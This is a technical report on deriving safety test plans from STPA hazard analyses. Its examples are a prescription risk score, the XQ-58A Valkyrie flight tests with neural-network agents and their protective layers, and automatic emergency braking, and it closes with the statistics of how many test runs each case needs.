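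PASTA, an open-source STPA tool that Petzold and von Hanxleden describe in the EuroSTAMP volume, automatically checks whether every unsafe control action has a matching constraint. A similar check could cover entries in a test plan.

The group's own analyses have gaps that such a check would find. The 2022 hazard table lists a leaked risk score as a hazard and links it to all five loss categories, but none of the 13 unsafe control actions leads to it. A plan built only from those actions would not test for leaks.

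In the 2023 analysis of facial recognition, Jatho and colleagues list 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions. Five of the hazards, including investigator bias and operator error or poor training, have no corresponding unsafe control action because the researchers chose to focus on decisions made during development. However, the acceptance test in the 2024 abstract relies on officer training, so a planner would have to extend the analysis before writing that test.

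A planner may also find tests that relate to no hazard. Some may be left over from an older plan and safe to drop. Others may exist because an experienced tester was worried about something the analysts missed, so it is worth asking why a test exists before deleting it.

### Errors that tracing would miss

Tracing only covers what the analysts wrote down. If their control structure shows the prescriber acting on the score but leaves out the pharmacist, prescribers could pass the integration test while pharmacists turn the same patients away. The plan would still look complete because every hazard in the table would have a test.

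The 2022 team did include pharmacists, but there is little research on how to check for omissions like this. In another EuroSTAMP abstract, Goerlandt and Laine write that researchers, industry and regulators have given little explicit attention to the validity of STPA analyses, at least in work on autonomous ships. They describe a review framework with questions for each step of the analysis. The STPA users who assessed it thought most of its checks were useful, but nobody had yet tested whether it improves an analysis.

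Training and outside review probably help. The slide deck *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) contrasts a project that had no formal training and no plan for reviews with a successful one whose team members took a two-to-five-day course and worked with an experienced facilitator. This is practical advice rather than a measured comparison.

Missing scenarios are harder to catch, because a reviewer has to think of something that is not on the page. Jatho and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on who is in the team, more so than in a conventional safety analysis. They say that their sociologist's contribution helped in both case studies, although the sociologist took part only in the first. In *TE of AI Enabled System Case Study*, a slide deck about testing a language-model system, Charnetzki (2025) also reports difficulty generating a sufficiently complete set of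 hazards.

The researchers found some of their scenarios by reversing a control loop. The programme monitors doctors, but doctors can also change their behaviour to improve the figures it receives, for example by dropping patients with high scores. The researchers suggest asking the usual STPA questions about the reversed loop as well.

The team takes it as a good sign that its analyses recovered hazards others had already reported. This result shows that STPA can accommodate such hazards, but not that analysts using it would have found them without prior knowledge. The team had read Kilby's research while preparing the prescription analysis, so a fairer test would use analysts who had not seen the known problems.

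The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that safety considerations are not always apparent until a system operates in the real world. The plan for the prescription score could therefore include monitoring how many flagged patients have no prescriber three months later, compared with similar patients who were not flagged. An unexpected rise would give the analysts a reason to look for a scenario they had missed.

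### How often a scenario occurs

Because STPA does not estimate probabilities, a traced plan can give as much space to a problem that happens once in ten years as to one that happens daily. Jatho and colleagues recognise this limitation and advise developers of widely used systems to consider how often the system enters each hazardous state.

Even a rare error can matter when a system is used at large scale. In one of the proposal's examples, a facial recognition system with 99.9% accuracy checks about 5.4 million adults in New York City and misidentifies about 5,400 of them. A test with a few hundred faces could easily produce no misidentifications.

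The National Academies define risk as harm multiplied by probability, and suggest that developers train components to keep risk below a set limit over a range of possible scenario distributions. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong and Huang, 2021) proposes estimating a learned classifier's reliability by combining evidence about its robustness with an operational profile, which describes how often different inputs occur in use.

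For the prescription score, an operational profile would show how common each kind of patient is. Testers could then give more weight to errors on common kinds of patient when estimating the total number of false flags. They would still need the integration test to find out what prescribers do with those flags, and the profile could change if doctors began to turn away high-scoring patients.

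## An aircraft flown by a neural network: the XQ-58A flight tests

Before a learned controller flies a real aircraft for the first time, nobody has data on how often it will do something dangerous, so the test team has to restrict what it can do and check that the restrictions work. The US Air Force faced this problem in 2023 with the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet. Its testers used STPA to look for gaps in the restrictions before the first flight.

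Bowers and Thomas described that analysis in 2024, in the same slides as the carrier-landing example. The slides give each finding in a few lines and do not describe the tests that followed, so the tests suggested below are illustrative.

### The flights and the agents

Neural networks first flew the XQ-58A on 25 July 2023, during a three-hour sortie over the Eglin test range in Florida, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* (2023). The laboratory had trained the networks, which it calls agents, with deep reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training adjusts it to earn more reward. Preparation included millions of hours of simulated flight and ten flights on the X-62 VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified for testing new flight software. On 22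 August the agents flew the XQ-58A against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, as King reported in *AI-enabled air vehicle accomplishes tactical testing*.

An agent received the aircraft's state, the safety limits and information about external entities. It flew the aircraft with three commands: roll rate (how fast to bank), throttle, and normal load factor. The load factor is roughly lift divided by weight, so a higher value makes the aircraft pull up, or turn more tightly if it is already banked.

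Bowers and Thomas list three reasons for concern. It is hard to explain why such an agent does what it does. The agents had learned in simulation and then had to fly a real aircraft. The aircraft and the agents also came from separate programmes, so neither was designed around the other.

The team had three layers of protection.

| Layer | Protections |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | An automatic cut-off disables the agent if the aircraft passes a speed or altitude limit. Command limiters clip each command to a minimum and a maximum. |
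| Autonomy software | Developers trained the agents in simulation to stay within the limits. An agent also disables itself if the aircraft passes one. |
| Test procedures | The remote pilot can disable the agent at any time, and must do so if the aircraft passes an abort limit. A briefing prepares the team for unsafe behaviour. |

### The control structure and the three sessions

The test conductor, at the top of the control structure, orders the start of each test point (one planned manoeuvre or condition), can end it, and keeps the aircraft clear of weather and other traffic. A pilot in a crewed chase aircraft watches the XQ-58A and reports by voice.

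Two people operate the system directly. The remote pilot can fly the aircraft and switch its autonomy mode on or off. The autonomy operator loads the agent's task, starts the test point and can disable the agent.

Below them are the agent, the command limiters, the automatic cut-off and the aircraft's flight computer, which moves the control surfaces. The agent has to request control, and the flight computer has to accept the request. Another piece of software transfers control from the agent to the remote pilot after levelling the wings and nose and steadying the speed.

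The analysts worked in three sessions. The first lasted four days, combined training with analysis, and covered only the aircraft. The second lasted five days, also included training, and added the agent. The third lasted two days and added more detail about the AI.

Bowers and Thomas also presented a paper on the work at an October 2023 symposium of the Society of Flight Test Engineers (SFTE). According to its abstract, in SFTE's *2023 – Patuxent River* (2023), the STPA came after the usual airworthiness and safety assessments. By then the team could change its procedures more easily than the aircraft, so the analysts focused on flight-test operations rather than the internal design of the systems.

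### The agent as a black box

The analysts assumed that the agent "could do anything at any time". They then asked whether the protections around it could handle every situation that might result.

This assumption meant that they did not have to explain the network or trust its record in simulation, which may not carry over to flight. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), a study that tested a learned controller on small drones, notes that such controllers often perform differently than expected in the real world. The manager of a military research programme on AI dogfighting reported no major issues on the X-62 but "some differences" from simulation (I-Connect007, *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*).

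A black-box analysis also stays valid longer. The SFTE record includes an abstract from the X-62 team, whose engineers could update an agent overnight between flights. A study of one network's behaviour would be out of date after such an update. But a gap in the command limiters affects any agent that sends the same commands, so analysts only need to revisit a black-box analysis when an update changes what the agent can command or what feedback it receives.

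Assuming that the agent can do anything also has drawbacks. The analysis can't rely on the second layer of protection, because both parts of it depend on the agent behaving as its developers intended. This is a sensible way to judge the other two layers, but it ignores any improvement in training and offers developers little guidance on how to train the agent better. It also treats a wild manoeuvre that the agent has never come close to making the same as one it makes every hour. A planner with 20 flights available still has to find out which manoeuvres are likely, probably from simulation.

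"Anything" here means any of the commands the analysts could consider, which were only those in their diagram: the three flight commands, the request for control and the self-disable command. If a software fault let the agent write directly to the flight computer's memory, for example, the diagram would not include that route.

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) instead analysed the interactions within the autonomous system, including those between a neural network and the safety software that checks its commands. In their hypothetical flight test, the network brings one aircraft into formation behind another. They also listed "soft" constraints, which the developers use to train the network but the software does not strictly enforce. For example, when the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally,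 the follower's nose should be at least 50 feet behind the leader's tail.

A tester can score an agent against a rule like this over thousands of simulated approaches, and the developers can respond to a bad score by changing the training. The XQ-58A analysis provides no such rule. But analysts need more information about the software to write such rules, and they would have to revisit them when the task changes. A team could combine the two approaches, using the black-box analysis to determine what the protections must handle and the soft constraints to reduce how often the agent needs them.

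### Finding 1: command limiters that check one command at a time

Bowers and Thomas found that the limiters could not prevent unsafe combinations of commands. They also found that the limiters did not account for earlier commands, so an agent could send a growing oscillation.

The slides don't list any combinations, but two are plausible. A hard pull may be safe at high throttle but dangerous at idle, because it adds drag and slows the aircraft. Many aircraft also have a lower load limit while rolling than in a straight pull, so a permitted load factor and a permitted roll rate can together overload the wing.

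This example uses invented numbers to show the oscillation. Suppose the limiter allows roll rates of up to 90 degrees per second in either direction, and the agent sends a new command every second. A bank to the right is positive. The agent is trying to level the wings but overcorrects. The correct roll rate, in degrees per second, would be the bank angle in degrees with its sign reversed, but the agent commands 2.5 times that.

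| Command | Bank before (degrees) | Roll-rate command (degrees per second) | Bank one second later (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | −10.0 | −6.0 |
| 2 | −6.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 9.0 | −22.5 | −13.5 |
| 4 | −13.5 | 33.8 | 20.3 |
| 5 | 20.3 | −50.6 | −30.4 |
| 6 | −30.4 | 75.9 | 45.6 |

Every command is in the right direction, and the first six are within bounds. But the bank angle changes sides every second and grows by half each time. The seventh command is for 114 degrees per second, which the limiter reduces to 90. After that the swings stop growing, but the aircraft keeps rolling between about 45 degrees left and 45 degrees right. The automatic cut-off might not act, because it monitors speed and altitude, and an aircraft can rock from side to side for a while without much change in either.

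An agent could learn this habit from a poor simulator. If the simulated aircraft rolled only 0.4 degrees for every degree commanded, multiplying by 2.5 would level the wings perfectly. The real aircraft would respond fully and overshoot. Delay has a similar effect. In this example, if the bank reading is one second old, any multiplier above 1 produces a growing oscillation.

To test the limiters, the testers need commands like these on demand, but a well-trained agent may never send them. The testers could therefore replace the agent with a script. In the hypothetical test described by Hobbs and colleagues, a scripted controller would likewise fly some of the test points for the safety software.

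The script could run on the ground, with the real flight computer connected to a simulator. It would send oscillations with different periods and rates of growth, and every combination of low, middle and high values for the three commands. That makes 27 combinations, or 243 if the testers repeat them at each combination of three speeds and three altitudes. Testing that many in flight would take a lot of flying time, but simulating them would not take long. The testers would record the bank angle, the load on the aircraft, and how long any protection took to act. One pass criterion could be that a protection ends the sequence before the aircraft has banked more than 30 degrees in both directions within five seconds, and the system in the example above would fail it.

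If it fails and the engineers can't change the limiters, the procedure has to compensate. The chase pilot could call out any rocking, and the remote pilot could disable the agent at the second reversal without waiting for the aircraft to reach an abort limit.

Bowers and Thomas recommend a mechanism that prevents unsafe manoeuvres. One candidate is the safety filter that Hobbs and colleagues describe. The engineers define a quantity *h* that is positive while the aircraft is safe and zero at the boundary, such as the distance to the edge of the test range. The filter then chooses the command closest to the agent's that satisfies

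dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function and α(0) = 0. If α(h) is 0.1 times *h*, with *h* in metres and time in seconds, the aircraft may approach the edge at up to 200 metres per second from 2,000 metres away. It may approach at only 50 from 500 metres away, and no closer once it reaches the edge. The permitted command depends on where the aircraft is and how it is moving, which a fixed minimum and maximum cannot capture.

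Researchers have since tested such filters on more realistic systems. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports simulations of the X-62 in which a filter corrected a learned controller's throttle, roll-rate and load-factor commands, which are much like those the XQ-58A's agents use. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a week of real flights on the X-62. The filter completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot tried to break the safety limits. This is fairly strong evidence that a filter can work on a fast jet, but an agent might send a pattern of commands that would not occur to a human pilot.

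A filter also prevents only what its engineers define as unsafe. A filter that limited the bank angle to 60 degrees would let the aircraft in the example keep rocking at 45 degrees. To stop the rocking, the filter would also need a rule about recent commands, so the scripted test would still be necessary.

### Finding 2: a cut-off that nobody could safely test

The team could not easily change the speeds and altitudes at which the automatic cut-off acted, so the only way to test it in flight was to fly the aircraft up to its real limits. If the cut-off failed, the aircraft would already be in the situation the cut-off was meant to prevent.

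Bowers and Thomas recommend making limits adjustable and involving testers early enough in the design to ask for this. An adjustable limit makes the test straightforward. If the real minimum altitude is 5,000 feet, for example, the testers can set a temporary minimum of 15,000 feet and have a script fly the aircraft down through it at several speeds, with the remote pilot ready to take over. They then measure how far the aircraft drops before it levels off.

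An aircraft descending at 200 feet per second loses 200 feet if the cut-off takes one second to act. If the descent then slows steadily to zero over four seconds, the aircraft loses another 400 feet. A limit 500 feet above the dangerous altitude would therefore be too low, even though the cut-off worked as specified. If the cut-off took three seconds to act, the aircraft would lose 1,000 feet in all. A bench test that only checked whether the cut-off sent its signal would not reveal that the limit was too low, because the drop also depends on the software that levels the aircraft.

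The X-62 has a more flexible arrangement. Hobbs and colleagues explain that its safety system confines experiments to a smaller range of flight conditions than the aircraft can handle. If an experiment leaves that range, the system switches it off while the pilot on board still has room to recover. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the system monitors more than 200 limits. One example from Hobbs and colleagues is a limit on how fast the control surfaces move, which might catch a fast oscillation sooner than a limit on altitude would.

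When an aircraft has more than one protection, the order in which they act matters. In Hobbs and colleagues' design, the filter has to act before the aircraft reaches the limits of the safety system. Otherwise the cut-off would switch off both the network and the filter before the filter had acted. A tester can check this by approaching each boundary slowly and then quickly, and recording which protection acts first.

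Virtual boundaries can also be used to test a cut-off that would destroy the vehicle. *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) describes a missile's automatic termination unit that a NASA team carried on a crewed aircraft in September 2025. The test put no missile at risk, and the unit correctly issued its termination commands when the crew flew across the virtual boundaries.

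Even with fixed limits, as on the XQ-58A, the testers could feed the flight computer false speeds and altitudes in ground tests, starting with a normal descent and then trying a reading that freezes or jumps. The agent gets its information about the aircraft from the flight computer, and the cut-off probably does too, so one wrong altitude, such as a frozen reading, could defeat both the cut-off and the agent's own backup, even though they count as two protections in the plan.

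Ground tests do not show how the aircraft moves after the cut-off, so the flight procedure would need a safety margin. The remote pilot could disable the agent at abort limits set well inside the automatic ones. The cut-off would then act only if the pilot missed an abort limit, but the team would still be relying on a mechanism it had never tried in flight.

### Finding 3: a pilot who could not tell who was flying

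The remote pilot's display showed whether autonomy mode was on, but it did not directly show the agent's status or actions. Autonomy mode could be on when the agent was not in control, for example when the agent was still waiting for consent.

The pilot's process model could be wrong even though the mode display was accurate. The pilot might wait for the agent to correct a problem when the agent was not flying, or let the chase aircraft move closer in the mistaken belief that the agent had stopped flying.

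Somebody else on the team may have had the right information. The control structure includes a signal that shows whether the autonomy is in control, and this signal appears to go to the autonomy operator. As a simple procedure, the operator could announce each change of control and the pilot could repeat it. The weakness is that a sudden change is most likely when something is going wrong and several people are already talking.

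To test this, the team could put remote pilots in a ground simulator and take them through each possible state: the pilot flying, the agent waiting for consent, the agent flying, and the software levelling the aircraft for a handover. The testers would pause the simulation at random moments and ask who was in control. They would run some trials with only the mode display, some with voice announcements and some with a new indicator, on both quiet and busy radio channels. They would measure how often pilots were right and how long they took to respond when the agent dropped out. The team might require every pilot to recognise a dropout within two seconds, or within whatever delay the recovery calculation allows.

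Bowers and Thomas recommend an unambiguous indicator of whether the agent is in control. Conventional controllers can have the same problem. In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, McCafferty and Bumgardner found that a display for a remotely piloted model airliner showed that the guidance system was healthy but not whether it was in control. The operating procedure told the operator to expect that the system would not take over. The ambiguity is probably worse for a learned agent, because a pilot who doesn't know what the agent would normally do can't easily tell from the aircraft's movements whether the agent is flying it.

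### Working around a fixed design

Bowers and Thomas conclude that the three layers were "effective but imperfect" and that the aircraft's own mechanisms would not prevent every likely problem. The team could cover the gaps by adding or changing test procedures, but Bowers and Thomas call this heavy-handed, and some problems needed "band-aids" because the design was already fixed. They recommend doing the STPA during design.

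Another drawback of procedures is that they tend to rely on the same person. In the examples above, the remote pilot has to respond to rocking, enforce tighter abort limits and keep track of who is flying. Each task is manageable when tested separately, but all three could come up within a few seconds. The plan should therefore include a simulator run in which the agent starts to oscillate near an altitude limit while the autonomy operator is talking to someone else.

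They judge STPA effective at finding new hazards and gaps in the test, and say it need not be the only method. They recommend at least five days for a detailed analysis, preferably in person, with the test team, the operators and people who know the systems.

It is harder to judge how much credit STPA deserves for the findings. The slides give no count of the hazards, and no other group studied the same aircraft for the same time with another method. The SFTE abstract offers a partial comparison, reporting that STPA identified new risks and undocumented assumptions after the usual assessments were complete. But almost any method might have found new problems given another 11 days with the right people. Thomas also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, so he was not a neutral judge. The three findings are more convincing than the comparison, since an engineer can check each one against the design.

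The flights do not answer the question. The Air Force Research Laboratory's release quotes an official who says that the first flight "proved out a multi-layer safety framework", and King writes that it demonstrated safety guardrails. Neither source reports how often a limiter clipped a command or whether the cut-off ever acted. If the agent behaved well and never needed these protections, the flight provides little evidence about whether they work.

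The X-62's record has the same limitation. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the AI dogfights. The X-62 team's abstract describes 12 flights with several AI systems. Even if nobody intervened on any of the 12, the true intervention rate could be as high as 22% of flights, at 95% confidence. That calculation assumes the same software flew every time.

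*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes plans for later programmes to put agents in F-16s with operational equipment and feed them data from real sensors. Trimble, in *Debrief*, reports that agents at Eglin have started to learn tactical intercepts in F-16s. With a real radar instead of the XQ-58A's simulated mission systems, an agent could act on a false target or miss a real one. The analysts would therefore have to add the radar to the control structure and work out which protections depend on it.

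## Automatic emergency braking: from unsafe actions to test scenarios and training data

The XQ-58A flew over a test range with a crew ready to take over, but an emergency braking system has to work on ordinary roads, where the driver may not be paying attention and the number of possible situations is practically unlimited. Its testers need a way to turn a short list of unsafe control actions into a manageable set of tests.

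### The system and its unsafe control actions

The example is a simplified car with a human driver. A camera sends images to a learned object detector, which labels and locates objects. A braking controller, written as conventional software, uses these results and the car's speed to decide whether to command the brakes. Sensors on the wheels, pedals and steering wheel send the controller the car's speed and the driver's inputs. The driver can brake or steer at any time, and can cancel automatic braking by pressing the accelerator hard.

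The two most important hazards are that the car gets too close to a person or object, and that it slows down so abruptly that a vehicle behind cannot avoid hitting it.

| Type | Unsafe control action by the braking controller |
|---|---|
| Not given | It does not brake when a pedestrian is in the car's path and the driver is not responding |
| Given | It brakes hard when nothing is in the path and another vehicle is close behind |
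| Too late | It starts to brake when the car no longer has room to stop |
| Stopped too soon | It releases the brakes while the pedestrian is still in the path |

The first entry also covers a system that is switched off, as Volvo's was in Tempe. Reducing one of the first two can increase the other, because a controller that brakes at every faint detection will rarely miss a pedestrian but will often brake unnecessarily. If a plan tests only one of them, developers could improve their test results by making the other worse.

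The controller's software can work as designed in all four cases. In the last case, for example, the detector might stop detecting a pedestrian behind a lamp post for a few frames, and the controller would release the brakes because its process model no longer included the pedestrian.

### Generating tests from the process model

*A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) describes a method for turning STPA results into tests for conventional software. Its example is a train door controller whose process model has four variables: whether the door is open, whether the train is moving, whether the train is lined up with the platform, and whether someone is in the doorway. The method has five main steps.

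1. List the variables in the controller's process model and the values that each can take.
2. Combine the values. Each combination is a context, and the train door has 16.
3. For each command, mark the contexts in which giving it, or not giving it, would be hazardous.
4. Turn each marked context into a constraint. For example, the controller must not close the door when the train has stopped at the platform, the door is open and someone is in the doorway.
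5. Generate tests that put the software in those contexts and check what it commands.

Their open-source tools automate much of this. They combine the values and write each constraint in temporal logic, a notation for stating that a condition must hold always, at the next step, or until something else happens. An engineer then draws a diagram of the software's states and the transitions between them. A program called a model checker searches every state the diagram can reach to check whether the diagram satisfies the constraints. Finally, a tool follows paths through the diagram and records each path as a test.

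Abdulkhaleq and Wagner tried the method on adaptive cruise control, using two Lego robots, one following the other. The software had three commands (accelerate, decelerate and stop fully) and three main variables with five values each, which gives 125 contexts per command. They reduced the 125 to 25 with pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values appears together at least once. They identified 32 unsafe scenarios among these, 18 of them for the accelerate command.

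The smallest test set the tool generated had 24 tests, which covered all 32 constraints but only 17 of the diagram's 32 transitions. The tool links a constraint to a transition when enough of their words match, so covering a constraint shows only that some test passed through a transition with similar wording. The researchers report how many tests the tool generated, but not whether those tests found any faults in the robots' software. They left a trial on a real industrial system for later.

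The automation also needs human checking. One published constraint requires the robot not to decelerate too late when it is following too closely and going too fast, but the matching formula in the paper forbids any deceleration in that situation. This may be a slip in the table, but a model check against that formula would reject a design that brakes when it should. The model checker found no violations in the paper's diagram, which the paper attributes to building the diagram from the same constraints. An error in a constraint can therefore end up in the diagram, the check and the tests without making them inconsistent with each other.

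### Thirty-six contexts and nine tests

The same steps work for the braking controller. Suppose its process model has these four variables.

| Variable | Values |
|---|---|
| Nearest object | None, beside the path, in the path |
| Car's speed | Low, medium, high |
| Driver | Not responding, responding |
| Road | Dry, wet |

They give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 contexts. Not braking is hazardous in the six contexts where an object is in the path and the driver is not responding (three speeds on two kinds of road). Hard braking is hazardous in the 16 contexts where the speed is medium or high and nothing is in the path.

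That leaves 14 contexts. In eight, the speed is low and nothing is in the path, so a false alarm would do little harm. In the other six, an object is in the path and the driver is responding, but an analyst can't mark these without knowing whether the driver is braking hard enough. Splitting "responding" into adequate and inadequate responses would solve this but increase the total to 54 contexts.

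Pairwise coverage needs at least nine tests, because the object and the speed alone have nine combinations. These nine are enough.

| Test | Object | Speed | Driver | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Low | Not responding | Dry |
| 2 | None | Medium | Responding | Wet |
| 3 | None | High | Not responding | Wet |
| 4 | Beside the path | Low | Responding | Wet |
| 5 | Beside the path | Medium | Not responding | Dry |
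| 6 | Beside the path | High | Not responding | Dry |
| 7 | In the path | Low | Not responding | Dry |
| 8 | In the path | Medium | Not responding | Wet |
| 9 | In the path | High | Responding | Dry |

Every pair of values appears in the table, but the only test with an object in the path at high speed is test 9, in which the driver is already responding. A controller that wrongly waited for the driver at high speed would pass all nine tests but fail to brake in the most dangerous situation, when the car is going fast, an object is in its path, and the driver is not responding.

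The nine tests include only two of the six contexts in which not braking is hazardous. Adding the other four by hand brings the total to 13 tests. Adding the missing contexts for hard braking as well brings the total to 25, and at that point the team might as well run all 36.

Pairwise coverage is more useful for larger problems. Ten variables with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but fewer than 20 tests can cover every pair of values. An analyst couldn't mark all 59,049 contexts by hand, so they would write a rule, such as "object in the path and driver not responding", and have a program find the contexts that match it. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner instead applied pairwise coverage before they judged which contexts were hazardous. The analysts therefore never saw 100 of the 125 combinations for each command, and could have missed a hazard that depended on all three variables.

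These tests have a more basic limitation for a system with a learned component. They set the values in the process model directly, so they only check what the controller does with the information it has. If the detector misses a pedestrian in the road, the process model has the value "none". Not braking is the correct response to that value, so the controller passes. To find the missed detection, testers have to control what is on the road and compare it with the process model.

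### From a wrong process model to a driving scenario

Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and his co-workers developed a method that does this, drawing on interviews with testing experts in the car industry. *The Science of Testing* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2018) concluded that a good scenario tests a safety goal and the ways a system may fail. It proposed hazard-based testing to supplement traditional tests of requirements.

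Khastgir's slides, *Systems Approach to Scenario Generation for Automated Driving System* (2021), describe the STPA version, as does an earlier talk in WMG's *European STAMP Workshop and Conference (ESWC) 2020* (2020). The example is a low-speed driverless shuttle, whose path planner commands the brakes. For each unsafe control action, the analyst asks what would have to be wrong in the planner's process model for that action to occur, and then why the model would be wrong.

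| Step | Shuttle example |
|---|---|
| Unsafe control action | The planner does not brake when the shuttle is moving along a valid path and an obstacle is in front |
| Flaw in the process model | It contains no obstacle in the shuttle's path |
| Reason for the flaw | The obstacle classifier does not report the obstacle |
| Possible cause | All the sensor data arrives late by the same amount, so the sensors agree with each other and a consistency check finds nothing wrong |
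| Values to vary in the tests | Speed, obstacle position, length of the delay, type of sensor |
| Pass criteria | The classifier reports the obstacle, and the process model contains it |

The pass criteria are negations of the flaw and its reason. The road layout, weather and other traffic come from a library that reflects where the vehicle is supposed to operate.

The delay scenario applies to the braking car too. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 6.9 metres in half a second, and it needs about 12 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. With a half-second delay, a controller that would have started braking 15 metres from a pedestrian starts at about 8 metres instead, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. The reported position of someone crossing at 1.5 metres per second is also 0.75 metres behind their actual position, and could be outside the car's path.

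A detection-accuracy test would not show any of this, because the detector's output is right for each image, however late the image arrives.

The team could test the scenario with delays of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 seconds, applied either to the camera alone or to every sensor, plus one setting with no delay. Combining those seven settings with three speeds and three pedestrian positions gives 63 tests for one possible cause of one unsafe control action.

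Khastgir's analysis of the shuttle started with 12 control actions and produced 70 unsafe control actions, 250 parameters and more than 3,000 scenarios, or about 43 for each unsafe control action. The slides do not report how many scenarios the shuttle failed, or whether any failure surprised its engineers. These totals show that the method can produce many tests, but not that the tests are good.

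The reversed pass criteria need a third criterion alongside them, for the whole vehicle. The detector could report the pedestrian correctly and the controller could still brake too late, so the plan should also set a maximum impact speed or a minimum gap between the stopped car and the pedestrian. The internal criteria remain useful because they catch cases where the car stops for the wrong reason. For example, a car might stop in time only because it detected a parked van behind the pedestrian, and it would hit a pedestrian who had no van behind them.

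A scenario becomes a test case only when the team adds practical details. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* lists what a test case needs, including an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and expected results. It applies to cars that can drive themselves at least some of the time, so emergency braking in an ordinary car is outside its scope, but the list is still sensible to use.

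Engineers can also use the control structure to choose the test platform. *Automating the Execution of Safety Guided Test Scenarios in Automated Vehicles* (2022) links the elements of an STPA control structure to simulated tests, real-world tests or a combination. For the delay scenario, a simulator or a laboratory bench would suit most of the 63 tests because engineers can set the delay exactly. A few runs on a closed track would then show whether the simulated brakes behave like the real ones.

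### Triggering conditions

Late sensor data is a malfunction, but a detector can also miss a pedestrian when every part is working, for instance because a low sun is shining into the camera. The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a hardware or software fault. It uses the term "triggering condition" for the part of a scenario that sets off hazardous behaviour, such as the low sun here, and suggests STPA as one way to find these conditions.

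In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) tried out that suggestion on a driverless car. They started with a single hazard, that the car gets too close to a pedestrian, and considered two ways this could happen: the car does not brake to a stop for someone in its lane, or it leaves its lane towards someone nearby.

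| Stage of the analysis | Number |
|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions identified | 14 |
| Unsafe control actions analysed further | 12 |
| Loss scenarios | 103 |
| Loss scenarios that could involve a triggering condition | 55 |
| Triggering conditions | 18 |

They set aside two unsafe control actions, both of which involved mistakes by a remote human operator. They also treated a pedestrian who had been in the lane for some time separately from one who had just stepped into it. A braking test plan should do the same, because the detector has far fewer images of the pedestrian in the second case.

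Graubohm and his co-workers found that the fourth step of STPA was too vague to produce triggering conditions by itself, so they added a fifth. For each loss scenario, they looked for circumstances around the car that could cause it and wrote down the weakness that connected the two. For example, a low sun can blind a sensor, and the car may react late if its perception system is not robust enough to cope. They also cite an example from the standard in which the triggering condition is a road sign and the weakness is in the classifier, which mistakes the sign for an obstacle and causes the emergency braking system to brake.

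A tester needs to know the triggering condition to decide what to set up on the test track, and the weakness to decide which signal to record. If the car fails to brake in low sun but the recordings show that the detector reported the pedestrian in time, something other than a late or missed detection caused the failure.

The analysts linked some of the 18 conditions to more than 40 of the scenarios, and some scenarios had as many as 14 possible conditions. This helps with planning because a single day of testing in low sun can cover many scenarios. But the number of links partly reflects how finely the analysts divided the scenarios, so it doesn't measure how likely or serious a condition is. Conditions can also combine. For example, low sun over a wet road produces glare from above and below. The 18 conditions make 153 possible pairs.

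The 48 scenarios that the team discarded mostly involved failures of control units or communication networks. Another ISO standard covers those failures, but the car still has to cope with them. Nino Gabriel of Ansys, which sells safety-analysis software, argued at the WMG workshop that one STPA can serve both standards, since most of the unsafe control actions are the same and analysts can sort the loss scenarios afterwards. This seems the better approach for a test plan, because with separate analyses, two teams could each assume that the other was testing a borderline case such as late sensor data.

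Graubohm and his co-workers also describe the method's limits. STPA starts from a list of hazards but provides no way to find them, so if analysts forget one kind of hazardous behaviour, they also miss all the scenarios that would have followed from it. Graubohm and his co-workers disagree with critics who call the search for causes random brainstorming, because each search starts from a specific unsafe control action. But they say it is still unclear how to check whether an analysis is thorough, or how well the method would scale from one hazard to a whole vehicle.

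### How many runs each context needs

The braking controller should give the same command every time it has the same inputs, so one run per context may be enough to check its logic. But no two pedestrians look quite the same to a camera, so one successful stop is weak evidence that the detector will work the next time.

Suppose the car succeeds in a given context with probability *p*. The chance that it succeeds in *n* independent runs in a row is *p* to the power *n*. To show a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence, testers need enough runs that a car with a rate of exactly 99% would have no more than a 5% chance of passing them all:

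0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The answer is 299 runs without a single failure. The requirement rises steeply with the target.

| Success rate to show | Runs per context | Runs for the 6 contexts that require braking | Runs for all 36 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 174 | 1,044 |
| 99% | 299 | 1,794 | 10,764 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 17,970 | 107,820 |

A team could do 174 runs on a test track. For most of the others, it would need a simulator and evidence that the simulated images affect the detector as real ones do.

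Good systems can also fail this test. A car that succeeds 99.9% of the time has only a 74% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, and about a 17% chance of doing so in all six contexts. Testers can instead accept at most one failure in 473 runs, which gives the same confidence that the success rate is at least 99%. The same car would then have a 92% chance of passing each context. Testers have to choose the rule before they start, because a team that adds runs whenever it sees a failure can eventually pass a bad system.

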